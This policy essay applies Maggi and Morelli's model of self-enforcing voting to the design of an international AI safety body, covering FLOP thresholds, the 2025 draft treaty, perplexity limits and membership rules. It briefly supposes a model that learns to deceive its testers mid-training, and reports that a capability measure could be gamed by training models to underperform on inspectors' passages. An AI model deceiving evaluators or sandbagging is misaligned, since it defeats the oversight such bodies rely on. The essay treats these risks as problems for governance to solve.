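*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, working paper 2003, revised and published 2006) examines when a majority decision can hold if nobody can force the losers to carry it out. In the model, a group of states votes repeatedly on joint measures, each of which works only if every state takes part. Each measure benefits every state equally but burdens some more than others, and no state knows in advance which measures will burden it heavily.

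Suppose each measure is worth 10 to each of three states and costs each state either 5 or 16, with even odds. A state with the low cost gains 5 and votes for the measure. A state with the high cost loses 6 and votes against it.

| States in favour | Chance | Total gain if all three act | Do they act if two votes are enough? | Do they act under unanimity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
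| 2 | 3 in 8 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | −7 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | −18 | No | No |

If everyone obeys, a two-thirds rule is better for all three states in the long run. Each gains an average of 1.125 per vote, compared with 0.625 under unanimity, because the group also adopts measures that help two states more than they hurt the third.

But a state that has just lost a vote can avoid a loss of 6 by refusing to act. In the model, the others respond by never cooperating again, so the state compares 6 now with all its expected gains from future votes. The value of those gains depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next vote relative to the present one. At a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 9 × 1.125, or about 10, and the state complies. At 0.8, they are worth 4 × 1.125, or 4.5, and it refuses. The break-even point is about 0.84. Below that, the two-thirds rule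 fails and unanimity is the best the group can do. Unanimity needs no enforcement, since no state has to act against its own interest.

Choosing a rule between two thirds and unanimity does not help. In a larger group, a four-fifths majority would outvote fewer states, but each outvoted state would still save 6 by refusing. The group would also adopt fewer useful measures, so a state that refused would have less future cooperation to lose.

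The discount factor is higher when a body votes frequently, because the next vote comes sooner. It is also higher when governments are stable, because they expect to be in office for that vote. States with similar interests can sustain majority voting more easily. In the example, the states agree more often if each number of supporters from 0 to 3 is equally likely. The average gain then rises to about 1.58, and the two-thirds rule holds if the discount factor is at least about 0.79.

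Whether a state complies with a majority decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose future cooperation is worth 4.5 to every state. A state that loses 2 in a technical vote will comply, but one that loses 6 in a sensitive vote will not. Maggi and Morelli show that for a middle range of discount factors, it is best to use majority voting for low-stakes matters and unanimity for high-stakes ones. They point to the European Union, which decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of members. Paying the losers can also make majority decisions easier to sustain, though it again tempts states to feign reluctance.

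The model shares Buchanan and Tullock's unrealistic assumption that nobody knows which side of future votes they will be on. Japan could expect to lose almost every vote on commercial whaling, so future votes gave it little reason to comply. The model also assumes that a single refusal to comply ends cooperation for good. The other states would probably not want to carry out that punishment, because it would hurt them too. With a milder punishment, members would have to be even more patient for a majority rule to work.

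### Which procedure suits which decision

Tacit acceptance or binding adjustments suit technical updates, which come up often and usually involve only a small loss each. Under consensus, the old rule stays in force while the technology changes. If the other members can apply the new rule to an objector's products, as ports can with ships, tacit acceptance with a right to object is enough, and governments accept it more readily. If one objector can undo the measure by continuing to sell, the rule has to bind everyone, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments do. Either way, the treaty has to define what counts as technical. The IMO's members could not agree on whether a charge on emissions was technical, and a fast procedure meant for engineering standards then became part of the dispute.

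Findings of breach should be decided by vote, because under consensus the accused state or a single ally can block them. Maggi and Morelli's problem is also less serious here, since the majority can publish a finding without the loser's help. If the threshold is a share of all members, abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Such a rule would have blocked the IAEA's recent resolutions on Iran, and it did block the OPCW's budget in the executive council. The greater danger is that the accused state shuts out the inspectors, so their access should not depend on agreements that the state can cancel after losing a vote.

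The Arms Trade Treaty's procedure is the most practical one for new obligations. States vote to adopt the text, and it binds only those that ratify it. A few opponents cannot stop the rest, and no state has to carry out a burdensome obligation that it rejected. The procedure works poorly if the measure depends on the participation of a state that stays out. Supporters then have to make joining more attractive or staying out harder. The Montreal Protocol did both, with a fund for developing countries and restrictions on trade with non-members.

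## Decision rules for an AI safety body

Outside the European Union, which has a binding AI Act, no international body can order a company to stop training an AI system. Existing bodies write guidance, hold discussions and draft declarations. A member that objects can hold up a text, but it has no veto over a rival's AI training.

### What the present bodies can decide

| Body | How it decides | What it can impose |
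|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Members agree on shared guidance | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel writes reports and governments discuss them | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | Membership fees, but so far no limits on AI |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Consensus in the G20 | Nothing, unless governments write it into law |

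Government institutes that test AI systems have had an international network since November 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain but not China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance document. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, but developers don't have to follow it.

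The United Nations has two forums on AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel has 40 members, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A July 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) called for the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

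China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) can make decisions without consensus. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to a ministry statement relayed in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). WAICO's council can meet if two thirds of its members attend, and it first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. Fewer than half the members could therefore carry a decision, even if China voted against it.

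But they would vote on little that matters for AI safety. The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO include matching supply with demand for AI among its members, helping countries build capacity, and aligning their strategies, rules and technical standards. They cover only civilian AI. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles, but its listed functions do not include approving or stopping a training run. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements just before the signing and found that WAICO was organised around development and access to AI rather than safety.

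Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
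- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement includes no thresholds, penalties or decision rule. The G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so one government could weaken the text. It also cannot bind its members, so those that accepted the text would still have to pass their own laws. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

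*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that companies and campaigners take part in many of these forums, but governments have the final say over the agenda and the commitments, which are not legally binding. An AI safety body with power over training runs would therefore be new, and its founders would have almost no experience from AI to guide their choice of decision rules.

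### Why delay costs more for AI

CSIS estimated that adding an item to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

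If the trend held, time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing by a factor of about 1,000. The best public models can now handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. By the end of a three-year negotiation that began today, they would be able to handle tasks that take a person nearly 14 working years. Even at Wassenaar's usual pace of one revision a year, time horizons would grow tenfold between revisions. The trend may well not hold for three years, and skill at software is only a rough guide to danger.

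Delay is also harder to undo with AI. A late control on thermal cameras still stops later sales, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot take them back.

#### A threshold that weakens without a vote

Many proposals would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Suppose a body forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and needs consensus to lower that limit. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a given capability takes less computing power each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, if members could not agree to lower the limit for three years, a permitted run could then reach capabilities that would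 have taken about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the limit was set.

| Years since the limit took effect | FLOP needed to match a 10<sup>24</sup> run from the first year | First-year run that a legal 10<sup>24</sup> run can match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
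| 3 | 9.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. If the limit had taken effect when that model's methods were current, it would have prohibited training another model of the same strength. About 21 months later, better methods would have let a developer train one legally.

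The members would have to lower the limit to 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> to keep its original effect for three years. One member that prefers the looser limit can veto the change, as State 2 did when new cameras fell outside the five states' control. The exact pace of efficiency gains is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains depend heavily on model size and have been much slower for small models. Slower gains would give the members more time, but a single member could still veto the change.

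### How the 2025 treaty draft would decide

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It also forbids more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on existing models.

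An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would run inspections and propose technical changes. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Change overall policy or the budget | Both Council members | Nothing changes |
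| Start a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run cannot start |
| Use a new training method above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | The technical body, with neither Council member objecting | The method stays forbidden |
| Pause a run that looks dangerous | The technical body, with neither Council member objecting | The run continues |
| Tighten a threshold urgently | The Director-General alone for 30 days, then both Council members | The old threshold returns |

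The United States and China, the first two members, could each veto any decision. China could block a large American training run by withholding its inspector's approval, just as CoCom's members could block one another's sales. But if monitoring during the run suggested that the model was learning to deceive its testers, and the technical body ordered a pause, the draft's current wording would let the United States veto that order. The article on training gives China's inspectors no separate power to stop a run they have already approved. The draft therefore makes it easier to block a run than to pause one, even though evidence of danger may appear only after training begins.

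Emergency changes to thresholds have the same weakness. The Director-General can tighten a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, which is much faster than any export control regime can act. But after 30 days either government can restore the old threshold by refusing to approve the new one.

Scher and colleagues try to slow the drift itself. They would ban research that makes advanced AI training more efficient, and would allow large runs to use only methods on an approved list. Under the draft, a new method is forbidden until the technical body approves it, whereas a control list leaves a new product unrestricted until members add it. Disagreement would therefore keep the treaty strict, but either government could also keep a harmless and useful method off the approved list.

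The Council also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term. The article on the Council does not provide for a deadlock over the appointment, so one government might be able to disable the emergency powers by blocking it. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, at the end of 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. Keeping the previous Director-General in office until both governments agree on a successor would close this gap.

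Most of these problems would worsen as the Council grew, because each new member would gain the same vetoes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that keeping the number of required parties small makes the treaty more responsive. They also call their thresholds guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Other proposals and the dispute over perplexity

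The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with Chinese and British co-leaders, proposes a system centred on the United Nations instead of two great powers. It emphasises equal access to AI and a voice for all countries. The framework is meant to have broad consensus and to act with authority and efficiency, but these aims conflict when states disagree. The body would rarely be efficient if every UN member could block a threshold, and the United States and China could be outvoted if a majority could impose one.

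On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Like the 2025 draft, the proposal sets a strict default, since a company without a convincing safety argument may not pass the next limit. Unlike the draft, it limits what a model can do rather than the computing power that goes into it, so it needs a measure of capability.

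OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that a model may not go below without further safeguards.

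Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival developer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable. A company might also game the measure simply by training a model to do badly on the passages that inspectors use.

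Both companies say they want limits, but they disagree about what to measure. Governments would have more reason to disagree, because each measure constrains some developers more than others. A country short of advanced chips might welcome a limit on computing power, while one whose companies rely on reinforcement learning might prefer a limit on perplexity.

Computing power is a practical measure because inspectors can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists. However, a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. A body could set limits on several measures and review any system that exceeds one of them. This would be harder to evade but would also subject more harmless systems to review.

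Changing the measure can therefore shift the burden from one country to another, even though it looks like a technical update. It should need wider agreement than changing a threshold on a measure members have already accepted.

### Choosing a rule for each decision

An AI safety body could choose among at least four decision rules: consensus, a supermajority, a supermajority that includes certain named powers (here the United States and China), or decisions by experts that stand unless members overturn them. The effect of the last rule depends on how many members it takes to overturn the experts. If one is enough, as in the 2025 draft, any member can still block a decision after a short delay. The table assumes that it takes two thirds.

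| Decision | Default outcome | Consensus | Supermajority | Supermajority including the US and China | Experts, unless two thirds overturn them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a threshold | The old limit stays | One member can keep it lax | A few objectors cannot stop it | Either power can keep it lax | The new limit applies on schedule |
| Permit a risky run | The run is forbidden | One member can stop it | Most members can permit it over a rival's fears | Either power can stop it | The run goes ahead if the experts approve |
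| Find a breach | No finding | The accused can block it | The accused needs many allies to block it | The US and China can protect themselves | The finding stands |
| Halt a run in an emergency | The run continues | One member can keep it going | The halt waits for a vote | Either power can keep it going | The run stops at once |
| Create a new obligation | No obligation | One member can block it | It may pass without the states that matter most | Either power can block it | Governments are unlikely to give experts this power |

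#### Updating thresholds

Consensus is the worst rule for updates, because the existing limit gets weaker while members argue. Letting experts decide, with a high bar for overturning them, would work better. So would a schedule written into the original agreement that lowers the limit 2.2-fold every year unless members vote to stop it. A single member that objected could then keep the old limit only by persuading others to vote with it.

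But a schedule can be wrong. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, after three years the limit would be about 3.3 times stricter than the members intended and would block research they had meant to allow. Experts can correct for this, but governments would have to trust them with decisions worth a great deal of money.

Lowering thresholds also means inspecting more people. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. If that threshold fell at the same rate as the limit, after three years a single chip running at full speed could cross it in less than 11 days. Universities and small companies would need permission for work that now attracts no attention. Members may reasonably want a vote before the rules reach that far, so there should be a floor below which the experts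 can't lower a threshold on their own.

#### Permitting a risky training run

The default here is strict, and a veto over the run protects members that the run might harm. But members will also block safe runs, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose.

Mistakes add up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe runs and approves 20 percent of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

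| Who must approve | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs permitted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two reviewers | 19% | 4% |
| All ten of ten reviewers | 65% | Almost none |
| Seven of ten reviewers | 1% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from seven of ten reviewers works far better than relying on a single reviewer, both for approving safe runs and for stopping dangerous ones. Unlike unanimity, it approves nearly all the safe runs, and it still lets through very few dangerous ones. But the reviewers' errors would probably not be independent, since they would rely on many of the same tests, and a model that fooled one reviewer might fool them all. Reviewers would also refuse some safe runs deliberately. CoCom's members suspected the United States of delaying their sales to help American exporters, and an American inspector who could stall a Chinese company's training run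 would face the same suspicion.

For the largest runs, where a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, it makes sense to give each power a veto and accept that some useful work will be blocked. That is harder to justify for smaller runs. Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train a model that designs antibiotics. Under the 2025 draft, one inspector's refusal would end the project. The technical body could exempt medical technology, but either Council member could veto the exemption. A better rule for such fields would let the experts approve a run unless both powers, or two thirds of the members, objected within a fixed period.

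#### Finding a breach

A consensus rule would let an accused country block a finding against itself. A rule requiring the consent of both the United States and China would let either of them do the same, and they are the two countries most able to carry out a forbidden run. The 2025 draft may have this flaw. It makes the Council responsible for approving challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites where a government suspects a breach. If the consensus rule applies to that decision, the United States could block an inspection of an American data centre. The draft supports each power's own intelligence gathering, so China could still look for evidence by other means, but an accusation based on secret intelligence is less likely to convince other countries.

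Experts can determine whether a training run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since that is a question of fact. Governments should vote separately on how to respond, which is a political question, as the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have done with Iran. The experts' finding could stand unless two thirds of the members, not counting the accused, rejected it. The risks are that inspectors misread the evidence and that a government that loses shuts them out.

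#### Emergency halts

A halt to a training run has to come before members vote, because otherwise the run continues while they debate. One official with technical advice should be able to order the halt.

The harder choice is how a halt should end. Under the draft, either power could veto one. If instead a halt lasted until every member agreed to lift it, a false alarm could stop a harmless project permanently. A compromise would be a fixed term, such as 30 days, during which nobody could overturn the halt. The experts could renew it twice, and after 90 days it would continue only if a majority voted for it. Without that vote, a false alarm would delay a developer by at most 90 days, though in a field that moves this fast, the developer could lose its lead in that time. Governments would put heavy pressure on any official with this power, so the body would need to publish its reasons and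 let the developer appeal.

#### New obligations

A new duty, such as a ban on a whole type of research, needs more consent than any of the other decisions. The Arms Trade Treaty's procedure, which binds only states that ratify, would stop a few opponents from blocking it. But under that procedure, 40 states without advanced chips could ban large training runs by a huge majority, and the ban would have no effect. A limit on the largest runs should therefore take effect only once the states where most of that training happens have accepted it. This gives the United States and China a veto over whether the limit takes effect. If there is a deadlock, no limit applies and the danger remains, and no voting rule can fix that.

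### Whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on a technology it considers vital to its security, and either could ruin an agreement by staying out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, both are pivotal parties in Underdal's sense, and other countries start to matter a little later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two rivals as drifting apart, but *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they had begun one by September.

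The objection is strong for new obligations and for permission to train the most capable systems. It is weaker for other decisions, because both governments have already joined treaties whose members can outvote them, including the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. China also stayed in the International Maritime Organization after losing the 2011 vote on ships' energy efficiency, and it founded WAICO with a two-thirds rule. None of those votes threatened anything as important to either government as leadership in AI. But a state may accept majority decisions where it has little to lose and insist on unanimity for the rest, as in Maggi and Morelli's model.

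A body can also avoid outvoting either power by prohibiting any training run above a threshold unless both governments approve it. Neither can then be forced to accept a run that it fears. The founding agreement becomes the hard part, since both governments must first accept that each can stop the other's companies. They might do so if each feared the other's systems more than it valued its own freedom to build. Under this rule, useful projects such as the antibiotics model can stay blocked because the two governments are quarrelling about something else.

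Renewal dates may make a government more willing to sign, because it will not be bound forever. But if the limits expire, either power can end them by refusing to renew, as with the sunset proposed for CoCom's list. If permissions and exemptions expire instead, a deadlock makes the system stricter. A two-year exemption for medical models would lapse unless members renewed it, which would protect against an exemption that turned out to be dangerous. But a developer would hesitate to invest in a ten-year research programme with only a two-year permission, and either power could threaten to block the renewal to win a concession elsewhere.

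The body can also restrict votes to technical matters and cap how much any vote may change. Suppose two thirds of the members could lower the computing limit by up to half each year, but any larger cut needed the consent of both the United States and China. After three years the limit could be as low as 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Offsetting efficiency gains of 2.2-fold a year would require a limit of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so the limit would be about 1.4 times too high, compared with 11 times if a single objector had kept it unchanged. The United States and China would know in advance how far the limit could fall in any year without their consent.

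Even a capped vote can do harm. If efficiency gains slowed and the majority kept halving the limit, it would block safe research in the countries that do the most of it, while losing little itself. Members could reduce that risk by making a cut easier to reverse than to pass, for example by letting a simple majority restore the previous year's limit. But that would also help a coalition of AI exporters to undo a necessary cut.

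## Membership of an AI safety body and the costs of leaving it

An AI safety body's voting rule binds only its member states. Other states can train whatever systems they like, and a member that dislikes a decision can leave. The body's founders therefore have to decide which states to admit and what a member should lose by leaving.

### Four ways to choose the members

The body could be a small group of like-minded states, such as the United States and its allies. The United States and China could found it together and let others join. It could admit almost every country. Or it could have tiers, in which most countries belong but only some vote on limits for the most capable AI systems. The voters would be the states that host frontier developers (the companies training such systems) and the states that supply advanced chips.

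| Design | Who could block a decision under consensus | Who could weaken it from outside | Who would probably see it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded group | Any of a few allies | China, and countries that rent chips to Chinese companies | The members and their close partners |
| US-China core | Either power, and later any state they give a veto | At first hardly anyone, later any country that catches up | The two powers, with others wary of a deal made over their heads |
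| Near-universal membership | Any of well over a hundred states | Very few countries | Most governments, but perhaps not the American one |
| Tiers | Any state with a vote on frontier limits | Few countries, if the benefits of joining are good | The voting states, and others if they get enough in return |

A group of like-minded states would be the easiest to set up, since the international network of AI institutes already brings them together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this the most likely form for an international AI agency. The obstacles to including China are its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to American-led chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage.

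The most detailed plan for a US-China core is the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They expect that the two powers together could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if that failed. This is only a prediction, but such an offer would be harder to refuse than CoCom's offer to neutral countries, because states could not trade with a rival superpower instead.

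The two governments took some small steps in this direction in 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps fall far short of a shared limit on training, which inspectors could not enforce until the two governments had defined what they were limiting.

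The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a precedent for near-universal membership. Belfield counts 178 of the 193 UN member states as members. A body that large could rarely reach consensus on anything difficult. The IAEA leaves many of its hardest decisions to its board, and its statute reserves some board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The more immediate obstacle for AI is American policy. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

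Tiered membership would apply the idea behind the IAEA's board more strictly. The chip supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so adding China would give a top tier of about six. China would object to Taiwan voting as a state, but Taiwan already belongs to APEC under the name "Chinese Taipei", and a similar arrangement might work here.

A harder problem is how a country could later earn a vote on frontier limits. If that vote depends on hosting a frontier developer, governments have a reason to create a developer, which would defeat the purpose of the limits. Countries without the vote would still suffer if a dangerous system escaped control. They could have equal votes on the budget, the choice of inspectors and the sharing of benefits, and two thirds of all members could have the right to send a decision on frontier limits back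 for a second vote.

Tiered membership seems the best of the four designs because it keeps the number of possible objectors small without excluding most countries. It does not settle the dispute between the United States and China, since both would be in the top tier.

### Starting with the most willing states

Many international organisations start small and admit more members over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, offer a rational-choice argument for building them this way, starting with the most committed states. Their argument bears on an old worry that the more states an international body includes, the less it can ask of each one.

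The order in which states join can affect how strong a control is, as in the negotiation among five states over thermal cameras. If all five start from no control and need unanimity, State 2 will accept nothing above 4. Suppose instead that States 9, 8, 7 and 6 begin without State 2 and agree on 7. State 2 can then join later only by accepting the control at 7. Once inside, it cannot lower the control, because the same unanimity rule requires every member to consent to the change.

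State 2 still needs a reason to join. Outside the body, with no controls of its own, it is two steps from the level it prefers, while as a member at level 7 it would be five steps away. Membership therefore has to make up for at least those three extra steps, perhaps by giving it access to the other members' technology. Wassenaar's founders gave up this advantage by letting Russia into the talks before they had agreed on the rules.

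Now suppose State 2 makes half the world's cameras. The four founders can still agree on 7, but the hostile army will buy from State 2, which also gains the founders' other customers and so has less reason to join each year. The founders may do better to accept 4 with State 2 than 7 without it. Starting with only the willing states works when their cooperation benefits them before the others join. A limit on AI training that leaves out a leading developer may not provide that benefit.

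The reluctant state may be the United States rather than China, since the American president rejected global rules in November 2026. A group that began without the United States would lack the country with the most advanced developers. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut its allies out of a joint AI project, they could combine the Dutch and East Asian parts of the chip supply chain with British and Canadian researchers and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. But Belfield calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

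Willing states could still begin with work that is useful even if reluctant states don't join, such as common tests, incident reports and better protection against model theft.

Late entry also makes updates harder, because State 2 can veto changes to an outdated control once it is a member. The founders of an AI body should therefore agree on how it will lower its computing limit before they admit anyone who might object.

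### China inside or outside

A body without China would leave a major developer unbound by its limit. If American companies stopped at the limit, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would soon catch up. The members would soon want to raise the limit, so how strict it could be would in effect depend on Chinese companies' progress. Belfield similarly argues that the democratic allies should not be "held back by complying with safeguards and monitoring that others ignore".

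If China joined a body that decides by consensus, it could veto a lower limit on computing power, a finding that a Chinese company had broken the rules, or the admission of a state it disliked. The United States could do the same to China. Admitting China is therefore much safer if members can veto only permission for the largest training runs.

China could also stay outside the body and make a separate, binding agreement with the United States, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and seismographs, which each side could use without the other's help. Satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, so an AI agreement would need inspectors sooner than the nuclear agreements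 did.

Inspections renew the fear of espionage. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest data centres and randomly chosen chips, to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring devices. Inspectors would then learn whether the monitoring works, but little about the model being trained. That might be enough for an agreement on how much computing power each side uses, but not for one on what its models can do.

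### Joining, suspension and withdrawal

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founders said little about how membership changes. Any member can block a new applicant, the others cannot suspend or expel Russia, and the founding text sets no notice period for a state that leaves.

An AI safety body could publish conditions that inspectors can check:

- The applicant's laws require developers to report large training runs.
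- The government keeps a register of advanced AI chips on its territory.
- Inspectors have completed a trial visit to at least one large data centre.

If the inspectors confirmed that an applicant qualified, it could join unless two thirds of the members objected, so a single government could no longer keep out a qualified state for unrelated reasons. Members should meet the conditions before they receive the benefits, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Argentina joined years before it controlled any dual-use items. A new member of an AI body could attend meetings at once, but would receive chips and a vote only after its own rules were in force.

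A state accused of a breach should not vote on its own suspension. Excluding only that state is not enough if all the others must agree, because a single ally could block the suspension. The European Union's treaty requires such unanimity before governments can suspend a member's voting rights, and Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other. A two-thirds vote of the remaining members, like the one that suspended Syria's voting rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is harder to block. A suspended state should lose its vote and its chip deliveries but keep all its duties, including accepting inspections, because suspension would otherwise free it from the rules it had broken.

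None of this works between the two powers in a US-China core. If the accused cannot vote in a council of two, its rival is the only judge, so either could suspend the other at will. A more realistic remedy is to release the other power from the limit. If independent inspectors found that China had exceeded it, China would have a short time to halt the run before the United States could exceed the limit too. That removes much of the reward for cheating, but using the remedy would end the limit.

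A notice period gives the other members time to respond before a departing state is released from its obligations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it one day before it would have taken effect, and ten years later claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI agreement should require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

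Three months' notice would also be short for AI, because the other members might need longer to train a system of their own in response. A year would be better, with all limits and inspections in force until the last day. But a year is a long time at the current pace of AI progress, and a government that believed it was in danger might leave at once and accept the consequences. Those consequences therefore matter more than the length of the notice.

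### What a member would lose

Access to chips is the strongest incentive for a state to stay. Belfield points out that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. A state that left would fall further behind each year. For example, if the newest chips doubled in speed every two years, the chips a state had when it left would be a quarter as fast as new ones after four years.

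However, the penalty for leaving is small at first. After six months the old chips would be only about a sixth slower than the newest, and six months may be long enough for a forbidden training run. A government that planned to leave could buy as many chips as possible, take delivery, and then give notice. The body could reduce this risk by spreading deliveries over time and limiting how many chips any member may buy beyond its declared needs.

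Access to other members' models can end much faster, provided the developers run the models on their own computers and let members use them over the internet. Members that want to keep this incentive to stay should therefore share access to their best models rather than the weights, which they could not take back.

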